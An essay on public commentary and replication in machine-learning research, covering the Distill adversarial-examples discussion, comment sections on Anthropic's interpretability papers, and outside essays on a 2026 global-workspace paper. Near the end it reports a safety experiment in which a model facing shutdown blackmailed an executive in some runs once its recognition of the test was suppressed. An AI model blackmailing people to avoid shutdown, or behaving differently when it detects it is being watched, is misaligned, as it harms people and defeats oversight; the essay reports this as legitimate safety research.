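In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Eric Wallace (2019) questioned whether the invisible changes were needed. Wallace briefly trained a network on CIFAR-10, to about 63% accuracy, and used it to relabel the 50,000 training images. Wallace then removed every image the network had labelled correctly, which left 18,768 unaltered images, all with wrong labels. A new network trained only on these classified 49.7% of the test images correctly.

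In a stranger version, Wallace trained a network to classify handwritten digits, then used it to label pictures of clothing as digits, so a dress might get the label "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures and these nonsensical labels classified handwritten digits with 91% accuracy.

Wallace explained these results as distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another from its outputs. The pictures of clothing contain no digits, so what the model learned about digits must have come through the labels. The same could be true of the original experiment, because a trained network had produced both the changes and, in effect, the labels. In that case, good accuracy after training on wrong labels would be weaker evidence about the photographs than it first appeared.

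The authors replied that the new network must be learning useful features from the original one, which was their own hypothesis. A mediocre network might label any image with a green background "frog", and a new network could learn from those mistakes that green suggests frogs, which is often true. They also used Nakkiran's comment to answer Wallace's. In both, the labels match the original network's predictions, but a new network learns almost nothing useful from Nakkiran's examples, so matching a trained model's predictions is not enough to make examples teach useful features.

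That argument rules out the simplest version of Wallace's explanation, but not the narrower point that adversarial changes are unnecessary for this kind of learning. The exchange also shows an advantage of publishing comments together, since with separate confidential reports the authors might have had no experiment like Nakkiran's to cite.

### The definition and the remaining comments

Both sceptics also attacked the definition of a feature. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh considered features that are weighted sums of pixels, for which

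usefulness under attack = usefulness − ε × sensitivity.

Here ε is the size of the permitted change, and sensitivity is how far a change of size one can move the feature. Blending a useful feature that has low sensitivity with a useless one that has high sensitivity produces a feature that is still somewhat useful but that an attacker can change greatly. The blend therefore counts as a useful non-robust feature, even though neither of the original features does. The authors agreed that their definition allows this but argued that their experiment rules it out, because the attack would reverse only the useless part of the blend, and the new network would then learn to associate the useful part with the wrong label.

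Nakkiran went further and called the definition of non-robust features vacuous. For any robust feature, one can construct another that has the same values on all real data but changes completely on inputs just outside it, so every dataset has non-robust features by definition. The authors' reply to Nakkiran does not address this argument.

The other two comments were less critical. Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks argued that non-robust features are one example of networks' well-known reliance on superficial correlations, and that the field should study robustness more broadly. The authors agreed. Reiichiro Nakano showed that robust training improves style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the style of a painting. Style transfer had worked well with an older network design called VGG but badly with newer ones. The authors ran their own experiments in response and found that VGG's early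 layers were almost as robust as those of a network trained to resist attacks. This finding had little to do with the paper's main claim.

In their very polite replies, the authors call the comments neat, creative or really cool, and present nearly all of them as support for their thesis. A reader who saw only the summaries could miss how much Goh and Nakkiran had qualified that thesis. The experimental results are harder to downplay because the numbers appear alongside the praise.

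### What changed in the paper

In their reply, the authors list two "non-claims", which are claims they had not intended to make, and promise to clarify them in the paper. One is that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. The other is that adversarial examples result purely from the dataset. A network's design may also affect which features it learns.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues revised their paper on 12 August, six days after the discussion appeared. In a new footnote citing Nakkiran, they acknowledged that adversarial vulnerability may also have other causes. In another, they cited Goh on leakage. They kept both footnotes in the NeurIPS version, with several changes to the wording.

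| Point | Original text | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Source of adversarial examples | They "are the result of" changing useful but brittle features | They "can arise as a result of" this |
| Role of the dataset | Vulnerability is "rather a property of the dataset" | It is "also a property of the dataset" |
| Robust features with random targets | Correlation with the label is zero | Correlation is close to zero, with a note citing Goh |
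| Definition of a feature | No warning about blended features | A remark describes Goh's example and calls for a better definition |

The paper thus states the first non-claim in an explicit note but conveys the second mainly through the word "also". The title did not change, and the abstract still attributes adversarial examples directly to non-robust features. An appendix to the August revision even calls vulnerability "mainly" a property of the dataset. Someone who reads only the title and abstract would find the claim that the authors said they did not mean to make.

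The exchange was a modest success by the first of the three tests. Some of the changes only soften the wording, but the statement about random targets was wrong as written, and the authors corrected it. They also credit Nakkiran with suggesting an additional experiment, which repeats their comparison of network designs using targeted attacks. On the second test, a reviewer raised the leakage error and the authors confirmed it. The main experiment held up well.

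### The same paper at NeurIPS

NeurIPS reviewed the paper the same summer, which comes close to a natural experiment. It published three anonymous reviews, all favourable (NeurIPS, 2019). None of the reviewers reported a replication or a new experiment, and none mentioned leakage.

The reviewers still asked good questions. Reviewer 1 asked whether the rebuilt images look like the photographs they started from, because a resemblance would cast doubt on the supposedly robust features. Reviewer 3 asked whether the result on wrong labels depends on the size of the attack. Reviewer 2 mostly wanted a clearer paper, with key explanations moved out of the appendices. Reviewer 2 also asked whether some training methods are more likely to produce non-robust features, a question close to the second non-claim.

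Reviewer 2 also thought the definition of a feature might seem too simple and suggested that the authors comment on it. They did so in the remark that cites Goh, so the discussion article was not the only reason for that change. Goh contributed a specific case in which the definition fails.

After the authors' rebuttal, Reviewers 1 and 2 each raised their score by a point, and Reviewer 3 left it unchanged. The NeurIPS meta-review, which sums up the case for acceptance, calls it a very good paper and urges the authors to make the changes they had promised. These reviews were probably adequate for deciding whether to accept the paper. Distill's commenters did not have to make that decision, so they could spend all their time on what the results meant.

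The discussion produced more evidence, but the comparison cannot show that openness was the reason. NeurIPS also published its reviews, so the two processes differed more in who reviewed the paper and under what conditions than in whether the reviews were public. Distill's commenters were experts who had volunteered through their own work or whom the editors had picked. They had up to three months and could put their names to a citable article about a paper that was already widely discussed. Conference reviewers usually have several assigned papers, a short deadline and no public credit.

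Some of the new experiments might have appeared without Distill, because the researchers had already started studying the paper. Few interpretability papers attract that much interest or come with code and data that make the results so easy to check. An editor organising a discussion of an ordinary paper might struggle to find six people willing to spend a week on it.

### The thesis since 2019

Some later readers accepted the thesis more confidently than the discussion supports. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, calls it an "unavoidable conclusion" that the features behind adversarial examples are more than overfitting or noise in a training set. That fits the examples made with the standard attack, but Nakkiran had already shown with black and white images that overfitting to noise can be enough to produce others.

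*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival explanation under a title modeled on the original. Superposition is the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Because of this overlap, many small changes to an input could add up to a false signal for a feature that is not there. The weakness would then come from how the network stores its features, even if every feature is sensible.

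The definition has also lasted despite the objections. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adopts it and specifies that the features belong to the data, meaning they correlate statistically with the data distribution. This alone does not answer Nakkiran, whose artificial features match the robust ones on all real data and so correlate with it equally well.

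## Comments and corrections appended to Anthropic's papers

Distill tried a looser form of public commentary the year after the discussion article. In March 2020 it opened the Circuits thread, a series of short articles on InceptionV1, an image classifier with about 10,000 neurons. The contributors wanted to go through the network neuron by neuron, but one small family of neurons was too narrow a subject for an ordinary paper. Distill invited critical comments from experts in adjacent fields and planned to publish them between the articles. It warned that the format might turn out to be terrible and asked readers to treat everything in the thread as early-stage exploratory research.

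Authors already in the thread decided what else to include. If they disagreed, an editor with no part in the work decided. At least one of the resulting comments drew a comparison without testing anything. The newsletter Dynamically Typed describes an article reporting that all 30 curve-related features in one layer were in a single one of its four parallel branches. Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes, neuroscientists at the University of Edinburgh, saw a striking parallel with the separate pathways in the human cortex. An outsider is well placed to notice this parallel, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether the account of the network is right.

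Distill's last Circuits article came out in April 2021. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* took up the same project for language models that December. Five of its papers from 2021 to 2023 have a section called "Comments & Replications", which cites Distill's Circuits thread and 2019 discussion as its inspiration. Unlike Distill, Anthropic's thread has no uninvolved editor, so Anthropic's researchers choose the commenters.

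### Superposition in a toy model

The longest of these sections, with ten entries, belongs to Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They wanted to know when a network resorts to superposition, storing more features than it has dimensions, so they built a tiny one and chose the features themselves:

1. Generate an input x, a list of feature strengths. Each is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1.
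2. Compress it into a shorter list, h = Wx. Each column of W is the direction that stands for one feature.
3. Rebuild the input as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of learned constants called biases.
4. Train W and b to minimise the squared error, with more weight on the more important features.

When features are often active, the network represents only the most important ones. When they are rarely active, it represents extra features in overlapping directions, because these features are seldom active together, so errors are uncommon.

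In the smallest case, the network must store two features in one dimension, so W is a pair of numbers. Elhage and colleagues compared three natural settings of W. With (1, 0), the network keeps the first feature and ignores the second, and (0, 1) does the reverse. With (1, −1), it stores both in opposite directions, so h is positive when the first is active and negative when the second is, which works perfectly unless both are active at once. As they varied the rarity and importance of the features, the best setting changed abruptly, which they called a phase change.

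### The ten entries

| Commenters | Kind of entry | What they added |
|---|---|---|
| Kshitij Sachan, Redwood Research | Replication and extension | The phase diagrams look quite different if another function replaces ReLU |
| Tom McGrath, DeepMind | Replication and extension, with an implied criticism | An exact solution of the smallest case |
| Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing, OpenAI | Replication | Similar plots for three parts of the paper |
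| Spencer Becker-Kahn, Future of Humanity Institute | Replication | Some of the key graphs, and plots that fit the general picture |
| Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer | Replication and extension | A way to train toy models without superposition |
| Tom Henighan and Chris Olah | Authors' own note | Neater geometry when more features compete for space or training runs longer |
| Marius Hobbhahn, University of Tübingen | Replication | Identical findings for two parts of the paper |
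| Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, Conjecture | Extension | A sparse autoencoder that recovers known features |
| Neel Nanda, independent | Extension | A test of the claim that features are directions |
| Fred Zhang, University of California, Berkeley | Extension | A mathematical reason for a pattern the authors had only observed |

No entry is purely a criticism. The first commenters worked from an early draft and wrote their own code for the replications, so a bug in Anthropic's programs could not have produced their agreement with Anthropic's results. That is good evidence for the experiments, but weaker evidence that the commenters judged the work independently, because the authors had invited these outside researchers after discussing preliminary results with them.

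Some of the additions were substantial. Elhage and colleagues had defined the "dimensionality" of feature i as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where Wᵢ is the feature's direction and Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length one. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and each of two features in opposite directions scores 1/(1+1) = ½. They noticed that the scores seemed to add up to the number of dimensions when the network packed its features efficiently, but gave no reason. Zhang connected the formula to leverage scores, a standard measure in linear algebra of how much each row contributes to a matrix. These always add up to the matrix's rank, which here is the number of dimensions. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, the two measures coincide. An observation thus became a result with a stated condition, and a reader can check it with pencil and paper.

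Jermyn, Hubinger and Schiefer's comment is more optimistic than later work supports. It suggests that, at least in some limits, a network might avoid superposition without losing performance. Schiefer was also an author of the original paper. In October 2023, Anthropic's team reported in the related-work section of a different paper that follow-up work on more realistic tasks suggested the result was specific to the chosen task. The original comment has not been changed.

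### The solution the authors had missed

McGrath solved the smallest case exactly, without biases, and found a fourth setting of the weights. When both features are important and often active, the best weights can be roughly (1/√2, 1/√2), which store the two features in the same direction and so confuse them.

Take two equally important features, each active with probability p and then uniform between 0 and 1. With equal weights, both outputs are (x₁ + x₂)/2, so each misses its target by half the difference, and the total squared error is (x₁ − x₂)²/2. This averages 1/12 when both features are active, which happens with probability p². It averages 1/6 when exactly one is active, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). The expected loss is therefore

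p²/12 + p(1 − p)/3.

With weights (1, −1) there is no error unless both features are active. Then each output misses by the smaller of the two strengths. The square of the smaller one averages 1/6, so the two errors together average 1/3, and the expected loss is

p²/3.

Equal weights win when p²/12 + p(1 − p)/3 < p²/3, that is, when p is greater than 4/7.

| Weights | Loss at p = 0.1 | Loss at p = 4/7 | Loss at p = 1 |
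|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), one feature only | 0.033 | 0.190 | 0.333 |
| (1, −1), opposite directions | 0.003 | 0.109 | 0.333 |
| (1/√2, 1/√2), same direction | 0.031 | 0.109 | 0.083 |

For features that are always active, the missing solution has a quarter of the loss of either alternative. Elhage and colleagues replied, with unusual frankness for a response to a reviewer, that they hadn't realised it could occur without correlated features. McGrath also found that the best weights sometimes shift smoothly, whereas the paper stresses sudden jumps. This explained a blurry patch in the published diagram. The main text still lists three natural settings, and the fourth appears only in the comments.

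The reply does not address the missing biases, which matter because the networks that Elhage and colleagues trained had them. With weights of (1/√2, −1/√2) and a bias of p/2 on each output, equal to the average strength of a feature, the expected loss before ReLU is p/3 − p²/4, the same as for equal weights. ReLU then turns negative outputs into zero, which can only reduce the loss because no feature has a negative strength. Such outputs occur whenever p is below 1. Biases don't help equal weights, because the network then has only the sum of two interchangeable features to work from, and the best estimate of each is half that sum. So with equally important features, equal weights never beat opposite ones in the full model, and the two tie at p = 1.

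McGrath stated the restriction and was right about the simplified model. The authors confirmed the gap in their list, so the comment passes the second of the three tests, though the gap is narrower than their reply implies. Another round of review might have caught this, but exchanges on pages like this usually stop after one reply, and seven of the ten entries have no reply.

On the first test, Sachan and McGrath get more credit in the acknowledgements than in the comments. Elhage and colleagues write that questions from the two pushed them to clarify their understanding of the phase change, partly in the paper itself. They don't identify the passages, and they published no earlier draft to compare. After publication, readers also pointed out related research, and Elhage and colleagues added a short overview of it.

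### Sparse autoencoders and a game of Othello

Two of the later entries reach beyond repeating the toy experiments, and both proved influential.

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge studied how to recover features from superposition, a problem the paper had left open. They trained a sparse autoencoder on artificial data made from known features, and it learned features almost identical to the known ones. They also tried three ways of estimating the number of features, intended for use on real networks: counting the autoencoder's unused entries, looking at its losses, and comparing autoencoders of different sizes. All three showed some promise.

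They reported that their first attempt on a small language model was inconclusive, and suggested that the autoencoders had been too small or had trained for too little time. Anthropic's team published its own sparse autoencoder paper in October 2023 and credited this group with focusing on the method while Anthropic was still exploring it as one of several options. A referee inclined to reject the work might well have asked the three researchers to get the method working on real data first. Because it was published as an appended comment, the unfinished result reached the people most likely to use it. But the researchers were also promoting a method based on its success with easy artificial data, and later critics found many problems with the method.

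Nanda's entry concerns a different assumption of the paper, that networks represent features as directions. Martin Wattenberg, one of the paper's authors, and colleagues had trained a language model on the moves of random legal games of Othello. A probe with a hidden layer could read the board from the model's activations, and changing the activations to match a different board changed which moves the model played. If features are directions, a linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations, should also have been able to read the board, but it could not.

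Olah argued that the model might still be using directions, but for different features from those the researchers had looked for. Nanda found those features. The model, which plays both sides, records whether each piece belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. "Mine" means black on Black's turn and white on White's, so a linear probe can't use that direction to read a piece's colour across both players' turns. When Nanda trained linear probes on "mine" and "theirs", they worked, and pushing the activations along those directions made the model play legal moves for the altered board.

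Nanda calls Olah's argument an informal pre-registered prediction, and it did go against the evidence at the time. It was also somewhat loose, since it did not specify one set of features, and researchers could have responded to a failure by looking for yet another set. The result is persuasive mainly because the features turned out to be simple and the intervention worked. It supports the idea that features are directions but does not show whether the model holds them in superposition.

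The page introduces Nanda as an external researcher. That was accurate, but in *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Nanda describes having worked on the thread's first paper. In the three-hour recording, Nanda comments on that paper, including which parts do or do not replicate. Such an assessment would have suited the paper's own comment section, which has no entries from outsiders.

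### Corrections by the authors

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", from December 2021, analyses small language models that consist only of attention heads, the parts of a network that copy information forward from earlier words. Its comment section contains a survey of later research and a correction, both by Chris Olah.

The correction concerns a diagram of how heads in one layer use the output of heads in another. Measuring this required multiplying several matrices and computing the overall size of the product. To save time, the software moved a matrix from one end of the product to the other. This preserves some quantities, such as the trace (the sum of the diagonal), but not the size, because AB can be entirely zero when BA is not. The software therefore measured a different quantity, which happened to highlight the connection the paper focused on and hide others.

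Olah printed the old and new diagrams side by side. The main connection survived, but two of the heads also relied on another head that was missing from the original diagram. The correction is exemplary because it explains the cause and extent of the error and its effect on the argument. Olah does not say who found the bug. The outsiders thanked in the paper for reporting errors had found typos and broken links, much as Distill's readers had.

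The thread's March 2022 paper is about induction heads. If a text contains A followed by B, and A comes up again, an induction head looks back to B and makes the model more likely to predict it. According to a change log from that September, the paper wrongly said in two places that the head looks at tokens (words or pieces of words) that came after an earlier copy of the current token, and should have said tokens that came before it. But the original wording appears to have been right, since B comes after A, and nobody seems to have reviewed the change. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student in Amsterdam, gives the correct version in a comment on the same page.

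Anthropic has also revised its methods without adding anything to the original paper. The October 2023 paper trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer language model. In its April *Circuits Updates* (2024), Anthropic gave a new training recipe and said that at large sizes the old one often produced higher losses, many dead features or many nearly identical ones. In another update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the team conceded that it still lacked clear evidence that its interpretable features were the "true features". These useful admissions are in the monthly updates, not in the 2023 paper or its comments.

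### Replications that did not quite match

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research contributed a replication to the induction-heads paper. Scherlis replaced a head's actual attention with the textbook rule for induction and found that about 65% of the head's contribution to the model's predictions survived, or 75% after allowing for longer matches. Lieberum found likely induction heads in the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo.

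Neither of them tested the paper's most ambitious idea, which Anthropic summarises as the hypothesis that induction heads are the primary mechanism of in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to improve its later predictions. Support that Anthropic did not select is similarly limited. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, call the evidence for induction heads robust but say only that the heads may be critical for in-context learning.

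The clearest mismatch is in the comments on a January 2023 paper that used the toy model to study memorisation. The network memorises individual examples when it has little data and learns general features when it has enough. Jermyn reproduced this overall pattern but got quite different numbers.

| Measurement | Original paper | Jermyn's replication |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples at which general features appear | 5,000 | 20,000 |
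| Number of examples at which memorisation starts to break down | About 700 | About 100 |
| Highest test loss in between | About 1.01 | Up to 5,000 |

Jermyn repeated the runs, got the same differences and could not explain them. The authors supposed that some training setting must differ, and said they weren't very concerned because they cared only that the transition existed. That is reasonable for such a limited claim, but a test loss thousands of times higher deserves more curiosity. Jermyn had followed the published description as closely as possible, so the description probably left something out.

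Jermyn then tested two explanations that the authors had offered for when general features appear. If the first were right, stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, would move the transition, but it didn't. If the second were right, the transition would come once each feature had appeared several times in the data. A threshold of about ten appearances fitted fairly well, though less neatly in larger models. This outside comment helped to eliminate the first explanation, and the authors printed the result.

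In a comment on the same page, Olah proposed a way to measure how strongly a network has memorised an example. Hobbhahn replicated the first results there and later studied the measure at length in *More findings on maximal data dimension*, where the summary says it "supposedly" detects memorisation.

Nanda wrote the only comment on the October 2023 paper. He reported that the core results seemed to replicate on another one-layer model and that many of the features were interpretable. However, more than half of the features were extremely rare, and nearly all of those had almost the same encoder direction. On one input, 95% of the rare features were active at once. The same direction appeared in training runs with different random initializations, so Nanda suspected that it reflected something real in the language model. The paper's appendix describes a similar group of rare features but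 attributes it to the training of the autoencoder. No author reply on the page addresses this disagreement.

### Why no replication failed

Counting each entry once gives the following picture. "New work" covers extensions that do not repeat the paper's own experiments.

| Paper | Replication only | Replication with new results | New work | Criticism only | Authors' notes | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
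| Attention-only models, 2021 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Induction heads, 2022 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Toy models of superposition, 2022 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Memorisation in toy models, 2023 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Sparse autoencoders, 2023 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **4** | **8** | **5** | **0** | **4** | **2** |

Twelve entries report replications, and none reports a failure. Part of the reason is surely that the results are sound. The toy networks are small and were described well enough for several groups to rebuild them from scratch, and people at rival companies got the same figures. Wu and Mossing remarked on how easy the replication had been.

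Selection must also play a part, because the authors chose whom to invite. They published no list of people who declined or who tried and gave up. A researcher whose replication fails will usually suspect a mistake and write to the authors, and may never produce a comment. Critics also had professional reasons for tact. Anthropic estimated in April 2024 that the field had perhaps 50 full-time positions. Its own team had 17 people, ten of them hired during 2023, and by then included Jermyn. There is no evidence that anyone softened a comment in the hope of a job, and Jermyn's comments were among the most searching. But Anthropic accounted for about a third of the field's positions, so readers can't rule it out.

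Outright censorship is harder to believe, because Anthropic published the mismatched numbers, the rejected hypothesis and Nanda's dissent about the rare features. The selection more likely happened earlier, through who was invited and which claims they chose to test. Most of the replications cover what a toy model does, which was never the doubtful part. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks. The only evidence on that question in their comment section is Nanda's result on a related claim and one inconclusive experiment by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge.

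Outside replications have also appeared on sites Anthropic does not control. The interpretability company Goodfire published *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, a follow-up to Anthropic's 2025 work on tracing circuits, on its own website. This reduces the concern that Anthropic selects which replications to publish, but readers of the original paper have to know the replication exists and look for it.

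## The invited commentaries on Anthropic's 2026 global workspace paper

In July 2026 Anthropic published a long paper on the Transformer Circuits Thread together with three essays by outside experts, one of which included a replication. The essays went well beyond the short comments Anthropic had appended to earlier papers. The subject was also more contentious than a toy model, because the paper compares the inner workings of Claude, Anthropic's language model, with a theory of human consciousness.

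### From a lens to a workspace

According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel and outside awareness. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a small shared channel, the workspace, which broadcasts it to the other processors. A person can then report it, hold it in mind and reason with it. Philosophers call this access consciousness and distinguish it from phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience feels like. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) claims that language models have something with the functions of a workspace. It takes no position on whether models feel anything.

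With a tool they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, they searched for concepts that a model is in a position to put into words, now or later. It has four steps:

1. Take the activations h at one layer, for one token. Calculate how a tiny change in them would change the activations at the final layer, both for that token and for later ones. The table of these effects is a Jacobian.
2. Average the Jacobians over many positions in 1,000 texts to get one matrix, J, for each layer. In one text a nudge towards "spider" might make "eight" more likely, and in another it might favour "web". Such effects mostly wash out in the average, which leaves the general tendency to say "spider".
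3. Multiply J by U, the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token. Each row of UJ is a direction that stands for one token.
4. For any new activations h, rescale Jh, multiply it by U and list the tokens with the highest scores.

An older method, the logit lens, applies U directly to the activations of a middle layer. It agrees with the J-lens in late layers but often gives gibberish in earlier ones.

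The J-space consists of all the activations one can build by adding up a few J-lens directions, usually no more than 25. It never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations. The surprising claim is that much of the model's reasoning happens in this small part.

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. In the middle layers the J-lens shows "spider", a word in neither the question nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped "spider" for "ant". If the activations contain three units of the spider direction and none of the ant direction, the swap is

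h′ = h − 3·v(spider) + 3·v(ant).

The model now answers 6. On 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time.

The most important control used a representation of the unspoken concept obtained without the J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues split this representation into a part inside the J-space, which accounted for 10–15% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed it on 28%, and on only 6% when they held the J-space fixed.

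The model could do other tasks without the J-space. When the researchers showed it a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, it said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. Deleting the strongest J-lens directions reduced performance on two-step reasoning to near zero but barely affected performance on multiple-choice questions. The comparison with a workspace is based on this division between flexible reasoning and routine processing.

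### Three essays and four claims

The essays appear together in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop the neuronal version of the workspace theory. Patrick Butlin, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long work at Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could be conscious or have moral status. Their co-author Derek Shiller was about to join it. Neel Nanda leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind.

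Nanda divides the paper into four claims, which also help in comparing the essays.

| Claim | Nanda | Butlin and colleagues | Dehaene and Naccache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific: the model stores intermediate results in an internal "cognitive space" | Strong assent, with doubts about details | Strong assent that accessible representations exist, partial that they form one system | Strong assent |
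| Methodological: the J-lens finds this space, and does so better than the logit lens | Assent | Partial: it finds an approximation | Strong assent |
| Pragmatic: the J-lens is useful for auditing models | Partial assent | Not assessed | Assent, without a test |
| Philosophical: the space is analogous to a global workspace | Withheld | Partial assent | Strong assent, with a list of differences |

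In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. On their theory, being conscious of something is the same as having it in the workspace, so nothing prevents a machine from being conscious. It would need to make selected information globally available and to monitor itself. They judge that Claude does the first and shows preliminary signs of the second.

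Dehaene and Naccache's main objection concerns ignition, the sudden jump in brain activity to a sustained, widespread state when a stimulus reaches human awareness. Activity from a slightly weaker stimulus fades. They write that the paper has not yet shown that information enters the J-space in this all-or-nothing way. They also point out that Claude has no body, no recurrent loops within a single pass and no lasting memory of its conversations, and they advise caution about parallels with the human mind.

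Butlin and colleagues consider the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that interpretability has produced. Their main objection is that the paper's evidence supports a weaker claim than its title. They separate three possibilities:

- A privileged set: some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning.
- A privileged stream: those representations also belong together, for example because they compete for entry or share the machinery that spreads them.
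- A workspace in the full sense of the theory: the stream connects specialised modules and broadcasts the same information to all of them.

They find the evidence strong for a set, suggestive for a stream and incomplete for a full workspace. The J-lens picks directions for their effect on future words, so one would expect those directions to have large effects inside the network too, even if each has its own separate route. Their wide influence is therefore weak evidence of shared machinery. Gurnee and colleagues did find attention heads that relay J-space content better than other content, but they reported averages, and each head might relay only a fragment of that content.

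Butlin and colleagues ran no experiments. They remain highly uncertain about phenomenal consciousness, partly because researchers built the workspace theory to explain which human mental states are conscious. Such a theory can leave out conditions that all human mental states meet but a language model may not, such as occurring in a living body.

Nanda had already suspected that a cognitive space existed. A model that works out (3 + 4) × 2 in one pass must store the 7 somewhere, and it is efficient to use a format that many parts of the network can read. This argument doesn't use the workspace theory, which suggests that the scientific claim may not depend on the philosophical one.

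The rival explanation that worried Nanda most is that the direction for "Paris" might be roughly the direction for "France" plus one for "capital city". Swapping France for China would then also change Paris to Beijing, with no intermediate step. Nanda thinks the paper rules this out for Claude, because swapping the intermediate concept takes effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer.

Nanda was less convinced by a safety experiment in which Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, could blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down. The model blackmailed the executive in none of 180 runs, but did so in 13 after the researchers removed J-lens directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". They concluded that recognising the test had restrained the model. Nanda replied that the removal also makes the model less likely to write those words, and what it writes affects what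 it does next. Nanda expects that recognising the test has some real effect, but the experiment doesn't separate it from the effect of changing what the model writes.

On the comparison with a global workspace, Nanda felt unqualified to judge and found the question the least interesting of the four.

### The replication on Qwen 3.6 27B

Nanda repeated parts of the work with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, two researchers Nanda supervises through the MATS training programme. They used Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and built their lens from 25 short texts instead of the 1,000 Anthropic had used.

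| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Questions in several languages | Replicated, for both reading and swapping concepts |
| Typos | Replicated |
| Word association | Poor scores, which they count as a success because their data allowed only one right answer |
| Swapping an item that the model is about to name | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind during another task | Moderate success |
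| Division of the layers into blocks | Similar but less clean, with four or five bands where Anthropic found three |
| Two-step factual questions | Some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept |
| Planning a rhyme | Failed |
| Arithmetic in several steps | Failed |

The table supports a more modest conclusion than Nanda's summary that the core claims replicated. Nanda considers the swaps in multi-step reasoning the most compelling evidence in the paper and singles out the poetry and arithmetic results, but those two failed to replicate on Qwen. On the factual questions, targeting the answer worked at least as well as targeting the intermediate step, which is what Nanda's rival explanation predicts.

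The replication doesn't refute the claim about Claude. Qwen is a weaker model, and Nanda suggests that the factual questions were too easy and that experimenter error may account for the failures. But the strongest evidence remains unconfirmed outside Anthropic, and nobody else can repeat the original experiments because Claude's weights are private. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the failures. None of the twelve replications appended to its earlier papers had contained any.

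The three also made a new finding in Qwen, whose vocabulary has single tokens for whole Chinese phrases. Several tokens that mean "what does this mean" appeared in the lens on ambiguous sentences. Pushing the activations away from these tokens made the model worse at recognising puns and wordplay, but merely deleting them had little effect. The test used two hand-picked prompts for each kind of task. Nanda calls the finding preliminary but takes the speed of the discovery as a sign that the J-space is worth studying.

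### What changed before publication

In late May and early June 2026, Dehaene and Naccache had several exchanges with Jack Lindsey, who supervised the project at Anthropic. They write that the paper was still changing, partly in response to their questions. They italicized what they added to their essay about findings that came after their first draft, so readers can see some of the review before publication, which is rare.

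| Question or proposed test | What Anthropic then found |
|---|---|
| Do concepts enter the J-space all at once? | Given a blend of two countries, the middle layers settle on one |
| Does holding one thing in mind interfere with another? | Arithmetic got moderately worse when the model also had to hold a concept |
| Are 25 simultaneous concepts too many? | In lists of unrelated words, about six were present at once, and one or two in any single layer |
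| Can the system link two items across a gap? | Preliminary results: removing the J-space hurt predictions across longer gaps but not between neighbouring words |
| Can it deliberately suppress an obvious answer? | Removing a concept from early J-space layers made failures to avoid it about five times as common, but left naming it intact |
| Does it register its own errors? | "Damn" appeared in the J-lens after the model failed to suppress a concept |

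The essay directly credits the commentators' proposals for the tests of gaps and suppression. For the other rows, it shows only that the results came later. Even so, none of the comments appended to Anthropic's earlier papers visibly prompted this much experimental work.

The answer on ignition is less complete than it appears in the table. Gurnee and colleagues followed sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a mixture of two countries' input vectors, (1 − α)·b + α·a. As they raised α from 0 to 1, activations in the early layers moved smoothly from one country to the other. From about 38% of the way through the network onward, the activations stayed close to one country and then jumped to the other.

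Dehaene and Naccache had proposed a different test, in which a single stimulus gradually grows stronger, such as an image with rising contrast, to see when it enters the workspace. Blending two concepts tests which one dominates, but doesn't show whether a weak concept would stay out. The jump also appeared in the full activations, and developed only somewhat sooner in the J-space. It may therefore be a general property of the middle layers that has little to do with entry to a workspace. Gurnee and colleagues say it is unclear whether the effect mirrors ignition in the brain, and the commentators kept their statement that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated".

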